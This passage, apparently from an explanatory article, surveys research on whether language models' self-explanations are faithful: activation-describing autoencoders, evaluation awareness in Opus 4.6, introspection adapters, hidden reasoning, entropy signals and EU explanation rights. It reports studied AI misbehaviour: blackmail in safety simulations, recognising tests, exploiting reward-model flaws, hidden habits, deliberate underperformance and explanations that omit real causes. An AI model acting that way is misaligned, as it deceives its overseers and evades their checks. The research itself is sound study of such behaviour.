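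The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before it replied, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

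### Whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested

The most widely reported finding comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Opus 4.6. In a simulation much like the one in which Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive, Opus 4.6 didn't attempt blackmail and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

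Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions referred to being tested by having a grader read those from 50 random positions in each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 clearly referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In ordinary use of Claude, the rate was below 1%.

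The percentages depend heavily on the rule of counting any of 50 descriptions. If each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, the rule would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of responses. The researchers accordingly treat the figures as useful for comparing conditions and not as estimates of how strongly the model believes anything.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should change. It was higher on tests than in real use. It also rose on all six evaluations where they steered the activations towards a "you are being tested" direction, and fell when they steered away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the differences were within noise.

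The blackmail test showed that the method can miss a model's awareness of being tested. The model's own text mentioned a test more often than the descriptions of its activations did, and even descriptions of activations right next to such a mention didn't reflect it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but argue that none of the three checks shows that this state is a belief. A state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. The steering result is some evidence against this, because the direction came from prompts stating that the model was being tested, but such a direction could also represent testing as a topic. A better test would be to change the state and see whether the model behaves as if the stakes were real. Gurnee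 and colleagues did something close to this with an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5. They removed words such as "fake" from its J-space, and the model then sometimes attempted blackmail.

### From good reconstruction to true description

It is tempting to trust these descriptions because the reconstructor can work from them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The reconstructor sees only the description and recovers most of the activation.
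2. The description must therefore contain most of the information in the activation.
3. A description that contains the information in a state describes that state correctly.
4. The description is therefore mostly true.

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. The J-space, which matters a great deal for unspoken reasoning, accounts for at most 10% of the variance, so a description could score well and still leave it out.

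The second step holds only if "contain" means that the reconstructor can extract the information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can show what a human reader would learn. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activation. The score would be the same, but readers would take each animal for the other.

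Existing systems don't seem to rely much on such private codes. Rewording descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the scores of Anthropic's systems only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in the system for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

The third premise is the weakest. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that lists the words a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The list of words identifies the activation, which may be enough for the reconstructor. The remark about bad news explains what the state does. If someone replaced that remark with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

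Denamganaï cites an experiment that supports this objection. Researchers started one autoencoder off with implausible claims. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version, but graders judged about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for the reconstruction score: deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. However, the trend was noisy, and it concerned only claims about the text the model had read. Deleting false claims on a related subject also hurt reconstruction more than deleting irrelevant ones, which suggests that the score depends on closeness to the subject as well as accuracy.

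A better defence comes from a test in which the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of one activation to say that even numbers were "penalized", then steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, and it gave odd numbers more often. The intervention showed that a word about the state's meaning clearly mattered, which the reconstruction score alone couldn't have shown. Šekrst and Geld suggest routinely editing the explanatory part of a description, checking whether the reconstruction changes, and, if it does, steering the model with the difference.

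A description can both identify an activation and explain it. For example, "plans to end the line with rabbit" may identify an activation because the activation represents that plan. But a reader can't tell from the score which descriptions do both.

The score can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the remaining two average to (0, 0), just as all four did. For activations and estimates of length 1, the lowest expected error is

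2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the description. It is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it. Lek and colleagues trained an alternative that also rewards this kind of information, and its descriptions had fewer writing defects and a smaller increase in unsupported claims.

### Invented details

Lek and colleagues also found that, for the four open models with autoencoders released by Anthropic, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For example, where a sentence gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

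These rates probably overstate the problem, because a correct claim about what the model is about to write may have no support in the text so far. But the descriptions are clearly much more accurate about what kind of thing a text contains than about the details. This one correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name.

Denamganaï measured the same weakness by having a language model pick the true account of a conversation over false ones that differed in one or two details. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result with a description of an unrelated conversation and 100% is perfect. Descriptions of activations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the transcript itself scored 92 to 100%. When the task was only to identify which conversation a description came from, scores for Qwen were 58 to 74%.

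More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods behind unwritten mathematical answers. They reduced false claims by adding a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague.

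Anthropic's researchers look for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring positions, since recurring claims were more often true. They showed this only for claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter for judging whether a self-explanation is faithful.

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions of activations reveal that a hint caused a model's answer, running the model again without the hint to check whether it had. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the score. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe makes it more likely, at least for those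 two models, that the activations contain this information and the descriptions omit it.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

A verbalizer is a full language model with knowledge of its own. If an activation reveals only that a text mentions the United States, the verbalizer can add that the country's currency is the dollar, whether or not the target model represented that fact.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two older methods on questions about currencies, athletes and similar facts. One was Patchscopes, which *NeuroFaith* used to check explanations of two-step answers, and the other trains the verbalizer. With Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes answered 38% of the questions correctly and the trained verbalizer answered 64%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the text of the question,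 without activations. When a verbalizer contained facts that the target model lacked, it often used those facts to answer.

In a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the two contain much of the same information. That prevents some errors but makes it harder to tell where a statement came from. Anthropic ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study listed this as something reward models score highly. AI auditors, none of which had the model's training data, identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one.

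Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had knowledge of the study in its weights and could have supplied the connection itself. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the knowledge comes from Haiku either way, but it means the descriptions don't establish that Haiku was representing the study when it wrote "chocolate".

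### Training a model to explain its own computation

Researchers can also train on answers they have already checked. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three kinds of question, each with correct answers from an existing interpretability method:

- What kind of text activates this feature? The answers were labels that an automated procedure had given to features from a sparse autoencoder.
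- What happens to the output if an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces one from "Paris is the capital of"? The answers came from running the patch.
- Would the model's answer to a multiple-choice question change without the line "Hint: B"? The answers came from removing the hint.

They then gave a copy of the target and a different model the same training to answer these questions, and compared the two. The scores below are for fully correct answers about Qwen3-8B.

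| Explainer | Effect of a patch | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The group attributes the difference between the first two rows to privileged access. The large improvement over the untrained model shows that training can make a model's statements about itself far more accurate. But a copy of Qwen can predict the effect of removing a hint by working out what it would answer without one, so it doesn't need to represent its own mechanism to get this result. It could predict the effect of a patch in a similar way, because the question included the patched activation.

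The feature-label results suggest that similarity is the better explanation. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of it scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, so a closely related model explained the target as well as the copy did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map between the two models' activations.

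### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report behaviour they had learned rather than individual computations. In this work from April 2026, they made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make every version describe its own habit. Each version had the weights

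*M* + *Δ*ᵢ + *A*

where *M* is the original model, *Δ*ᵢ adds habit *i*, and *A* is the adapter. Only *A* changed during this training, so the same adapter had to work for all the habits. A second phase trained it to prefer accurate reports over plausible wrong ones.

The ground truth in the adapter's training is the habit that the researchers put into the model, so the adapter learns to report what a model tends to do. Its training includes no information about which activations produce the behaviour.

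The group tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to admit them. At least one of an AI investigator's ten guesses was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, adding a single trained vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, which suggests that the model already had much of the information and needed only a small change to report it.

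### Questions outside the training

Both kinds of training reward correct answers only where researchers can already check them. A model can learn to predict the effects of hints without getting any better at explaining why it diagnosed acid reflux, a question nobody has the correct answer to. Li, Guo and colleagues trained separate explainers for their three kinds of question, so their results don't show that learning one helps with another. *Introspective Interpretability*, by the study's lead author, Belinda Li, lists such transfer among the open problems. She also points out that training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, which makes the original answers out of date. Her group avoided this by training a copy and leaving the target model unchanged.

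The adapters transferred to some unfamiliar models, but with limits. In tests on Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues increased the kinds of habit in the training set from one to seven, and the rate of correct reports on new habits of the same kinds rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five kinds, then levelled off.

The adapter for Llama also produced descriptions of 16 of the 52 habits of a model built like the Haiku that favored chocolate. Without the adapter, the model's answers revealed only 2. But the adapter's descriptions never included the motive that connected the habits. Its training had always paired one model with one habit, so it had never required finding a common cause.

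Adapters also produce false reports. When the researchers applied one to the original model, it often described habits from the adapter's training set that the model didn't have. An adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies when applied to two models trained to underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% when applied to similar models without that training. One such report would therefore only about double the odds that a model was hiding what it could do.

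## What users, developers and auditors can inspect

The most direct tests of a model's account of itself all require its weights, which most people who ask a chatbot for its reasons don't have. Companies withhold some information that they could release by changing a setting. OpenAI, for example, stores the chain of thought that its closed models write but doesn't show it. Other information will take further research to obtain, because nobody inside or outside the companies can yet interpret the numbers that contain it. Anthropic's researchers can record every activation in Claude but still can't translate most of them into reasons.

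The table shows what people with different kinds of access can usually see. Its first two columns of entries describe the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| | Chat user | API developer | User of downloadable weights | Company researcher or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reasoning summary** | often | on request | not needed | yes |
| **Raw reasoning** | no | no | yes | yes, if the company allows it |
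| **Token probabilities** | no | for some models | yes | yes, if the company allows it |
| **Activations** | no | no | yes | yes, if the company allows it |
| **Weights** | no | no | yes | yes, if the company allows it |
| **Training data** | no | no | rarely | yes, if the company allows it |

Developers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it prompts. Outside auditors see only what a company agrees to show them, which may be no more than a developer sees. Most downloadable models come without their training data. OLMo 2 is an exception, so Šekrst could trace the model's descriptions of itself to particular texts. A "yes" for activations means only that someone can record them.

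### What companies show of the reasoning

All three companies replace the chain of thought with a summary. OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra or its other hosted models. Developers can request a summary, and they can see the number of reasoning tokens because they are billed for them. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model is asked for the capital of France. In the summary, the model considers adding a hint of the city's charm, but its answer is one plain sentence. A reader can't tell whether the original reasoning mentioned charm or the summary introduced it.

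According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes summaries of it, which the API leaves out for recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 unless the developer asks for them. The API may also refuse a request to put the internal reasoning into the answer. Google offers summaries for its Gemini models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can send back with the next message but can't read.

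Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives two reasons for the encryption. The first is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output to copy its abilities. The copy could gain those abilities without Anthropic's safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks. The second is privacy, since reasoning can contain personal information that would leak if someone shared a transcript. OpenAI also cites distillation as a reason for restricting how developers reuse encrypted reasoning.

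In *Massive Regression*, a 2025 forum thread, developers complained about losing access to Gemini's raw reasoning. A Google employee explained in reply that very few people read it in the Gemini app. The employee accepted that developers had good uses for it and suggested that raw reasoning might one day become a critical requirement for AI systems.

These are understandable reasons not to publish the text to everyone, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a contract. The text is readable, and OpenAI lets anyone read the full reasoning of gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says its hosted models won't offer this "for the time being".

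A summary can also leave out information. In Young's hint tests, chains of thought acknowledged an influential hint in about 70% of cases. If summaries kept a hypothetical 80% of those acknowledgements, readers would see them in only 56% of cases. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but outsiders can't check this without the original.

Hidden reasoning also affects a model's later explanations of its answers. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 don't receive the reasoning from earlier turns, so they explain an answer without the text that led to it. GPT-5.6 models do receive that reasoning if it is available, so their explanations could be more accurate than anything a user could infer from the visible conversation.

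### What token probabilities would add

A model also computes probabilities for every token it writes, and these could show uncertainty that the text hides. The usual measure is entropy:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

In the earlier example with four candidate tokens, the probabilities were 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, which gives an entropy of 1.39 bits. If they had been 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy would have been 0.24 bits. The program would probably have picked the same token in both cases, so a reader would have seen no difference.

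In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions, and that companies should therefore release signals such as entropy. They support this with two proofs and an experiment.

In their first proof, someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. Suppose "honest" means doing the right thing at least 90% of the time in each case. A model that sees only the question behaves the same way in both cases, so it would have to answer at least 90% of the time and also decline at least 90% of the time. This is impossible because those probabilities add up to more than 100%.

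The proof is correct, but it assumes the model is the same in both worlds. If the study existed and the training text discussed it, training would have produced different weights and perhaps a different answer. So the proof applies only to facts that didn't affect the model's weights. It also can't show that entropy would help, because a model computes its token probabilities from the question and its weights. If both are the same in the two worlds, the entropy is too.

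The second proof is about training, in which a supervisor rewards good answers but lacks the resources to check them all. If the supervisor can't tell whether a claim about Dr. Yamamoto is true, it gives the claim the same reward either way, so the model can't learn from that reward when to decline. However, the model also learns from the answers that the supervisor can check. It might learn to decline questions about invented people whose names are easy to look up, then do the same with obscure ones. Mason and Anand don't cover the preparation of training data, although developers would probably teach this at that stage.

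Their definition of text-only observation also limits the supervisor to one response. But a user can ask about Dr. Yamamoto's study ten times in separate chats. If the model reports several different conclusions, the user can see its uncertainty from the text alone. Mason and Anand discuss a method of this kind but compare entropy only with features of single answers, such as length.

The case for entropy therefore depends on the experiment. Mason and Anand gave four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 100 questions with known answers and 100 that invited invention, for instance about diseases that don't exist. Entropy separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.757, while no feature of the text exceeded 0.70. They then calculated how accurate the system would be if someone checked the most suspicious answers and replaced any inventions with a refusal:

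| Share of answers checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Without any checks, accuracy was 75.8%. Entropy was consistently better than length, but only by about 3 or 4 percentage points.

In the paper, the models expressed more confidence in their invented answers than in their correct ones. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36 for detecting correct answers, but reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72. On these questions, a supervisor who distrusted confident answers would have done almost as well as one who used entropy. This counts against the claim that text carries no reliable signal, although the reversed relationship might not hold for other models or questions.

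Entropy can also be misleading. Models' invented citations had lower entropy than their real ones, because it is easy to write something that looks like a reference. A practised refusal also has low entropy, so by this measure it looks like a confident fact. An entropy threshold chosen when half the questions have no answer would need adjusting for ordinary use. Even when entropy correctly indicates how sure a model was of its words, it can't show whether the model's stated reasons produced the answer.

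Mason and Anand did not test closed models that hide their token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can get these probabilities only with reasoning switched off, which isn't possible in GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 models also reject requests to switch it off. The models still compute the probabilities for every answer, so this is another case of withheld information.

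### A test that a chat user can run

A chat user can still learn something about what influences a model by changing one detail of a prompt. This is a home version of the research on predicting a model's answers to altered questions. Suppose someone wants to know whether an assistant treats older job applicants differently:

1. They write an application for an invented warehouse supervisor aged 34 and make a copy in which the only change is the age, now 58. The work history covers just the last ten years, so that it fits both.
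2. They turn off the assistant's memory of past chats, open a new chat for every run, and ask whether to invite the person to an interview. The assistant has to answer yes or no and then give its main reasons.
3. They run each version 20 times, alternating between the two.
4. They count the answers and list the reasons.

In an invented example, the assistant recommends an interview in 16 of 20 runs when the applicant's age is given as 34, and in 9 of 20 when it is given as 58. If age had no effect and the assistant recommended an interview 62.5% of the time at both ages, a single run at each age would still give different answers 47% of the time, so one pair of answers is very weak evidence. With 20 runs at each age, a gap of at least 7 recommendations would arise by chance in about 3% of experiments, so this result is fairly good evidence that age matters. Repeating the test with other applications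 would strengthen it.

The next step is to compare this with the stated reasons. Suppose the 11 rejections of the older applicant all mention limited experience with scheduling software and never mention age. Both versions contain the same sentence about the software, so that sentence alone can't explain the different results. The explanations have left out a cause, as a model's explanations did when a hint changed its answer. The software may still have mattered, for instance if the model treated the same gap in experience as more serious in someone of 58.

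The test can't show which rejections were due to age. The assistant also rejected the 34-year-old 4 times, so about 4 of the 11 rejections at age 58 would probably have happened anyway. The test also can't show how the age changed the answer inside the network, or whether the model represents the applicant as "too old". If the assistant had mentioned age each time, its explanations would have matched the overall pattern, but some could still have been wrong about the reason for an individual answer.

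Finding no difference in 20 runs of each version would be weak evidence of fairness, because with yes rates around 60%, the margin of error on the difference is about 30 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 185 runs of each. Testing many details makes false positives more likely. If none of ten details matters, there is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level.

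The result also applies only to this assistant and this wording. An employer's recruitment software may use a different model with its own instructions. One reason to use separate chats is that the assistant might recognise two nearly identical applications in the same chat as a test of bias. A single application that gives an age for no obvious reason could also look like a test.

Developers can run the same test hundreds of times automatically and record the exact model used. But they can't remove the randomness from GPT-6 Astra's answers, because OpenAI doesn't let them set the temperature while reasoning is on.

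### The same question with downloadable weights

Someone with a model's weights could learn much more from the two job applications. If the model answers without written reasoning, the softmax gives the probability of "yes" directly. Two runs could show that this probability is 80% at age 34 and 45% at age 58, with no sampling error. If the model reasons in writing first, the probability depends on the text it has produced, so the user still needs repeated runs but can read every chain of thought in full.

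The user could then trace the age through the network by patching the activation at "34" into the run with "58", one layer at a time. If the patch changes the answer at layer 10 but not at layer 20, the model has probably moved the information to other positions by layer 20. The user could also subtract a direction for old age and see whether the gap in recommendations closes. Subtracting a random direction of the same size would serve as a control.

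Several free tools save people from building everything themselves:

- Neuronpedia's public version of the Jacobian lens shows which words the model was disposed to say at each layer. A reading such as "retirement" in the older applicant's file would suggest an intermediate idea to test by swapping it for another.
- Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for four open models. Given how many details they invent, they are better for suggesting what to look for than for settling anything.
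- Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, is a large collection of sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma models. It works like a feature dictionary, in which users can look up the texts that activate a feature and then see whether the feature is active in the application.

This work requires computing hardware that is modest by research standards but not trivial. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. People without that hardware can use the Jacobian lens in a browser, but only on the models that Neuronpedia offers.

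Even a user with every tool may not get a complete answer. They could show that a direction for age affected the recommendation and still not know how the network combined age with the work history. Current methods cannot recover that information, even when nothing is withheld from the user.

### From open models to closed ones

Most interpretability research that outsiders can repeat uses open models, while most chat users talk to closed ones. General findings about open models are the most likely to apply to closed ones. Schiekiera and colleagues found that open models from different developers arrange common nouns in similar ways, and Nanda reports that the core claims about Claude's J-space also held for Qwen 3.6 27B. Closed models therefore probably also represent many concepts as directions and leave some causes out of their explanations.

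The share of hints that an open model acknowledges is a poor estimate of the share for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Even among the open models that Young tested, the share varied widely, and model size explained little of the variation.

The entropy results also show how agreement can weaken as models become more varied. Mason and Anand found that their four small models tended to produce high entropy on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.762. In a second set of models, which included the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, the correlation was 0.36. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, because they had the probabilities of only the top five tokens for the second set. Entropy still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in all five new models, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88.

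Closed models may also differ in design from open ones. If GPT-6 Astra passes activations through the same layers several times, as Forkast reports, tools built for one pass per token would need changes. Even if the designs matched, activations from Qwen couldn't show why Claude rejected a particular job applicant. Investigating that would require access to Claude's internals.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

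A real applicant rejected by an employer's software might have a legal right to an explanation. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

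The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and understandable. The court suggested that the company could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

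A printout of a model's activations would fail this standard, and so would a fluent self-explanation that didn't describe the procedure actually used. The court's suggestion resembles the test with two ages, which a company can run without understanding the model's internals. But this right covers only fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer could argue that it doesn't apply if a manager makes the final choice. However, the court ruled in an earlier case that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

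Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can demand an explanation if someone bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and access to essential services, but the article exempts critical infrastructure. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and other laws can make exceptions.

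The duty falls on the deployer, which here is the employer, not the company that built the model. The employer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It could explain the role by stating, for example, that the software scored each application and a manager read only the top ten. The main elements are harder to explain if the score came from a closed language model, because the employer may see only a summary of the model's reasoning. The employer could easily pass on the model's stated reasons, but these might omit the applicant's age even if it affected the score. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which an incomplete list of reasons wouldn't do.

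It is less clear when people can first use this right. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't appear to affect the right, which should have applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave the same date in a consumer manual before the amendment.

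However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that no recruitment system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article too. The applicant's reading fits the dates better, but nobody can rely on it until a court or regulator settles the question. The GDPR right doesn't depend on this dispute. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that these were still under negotiation when the amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.
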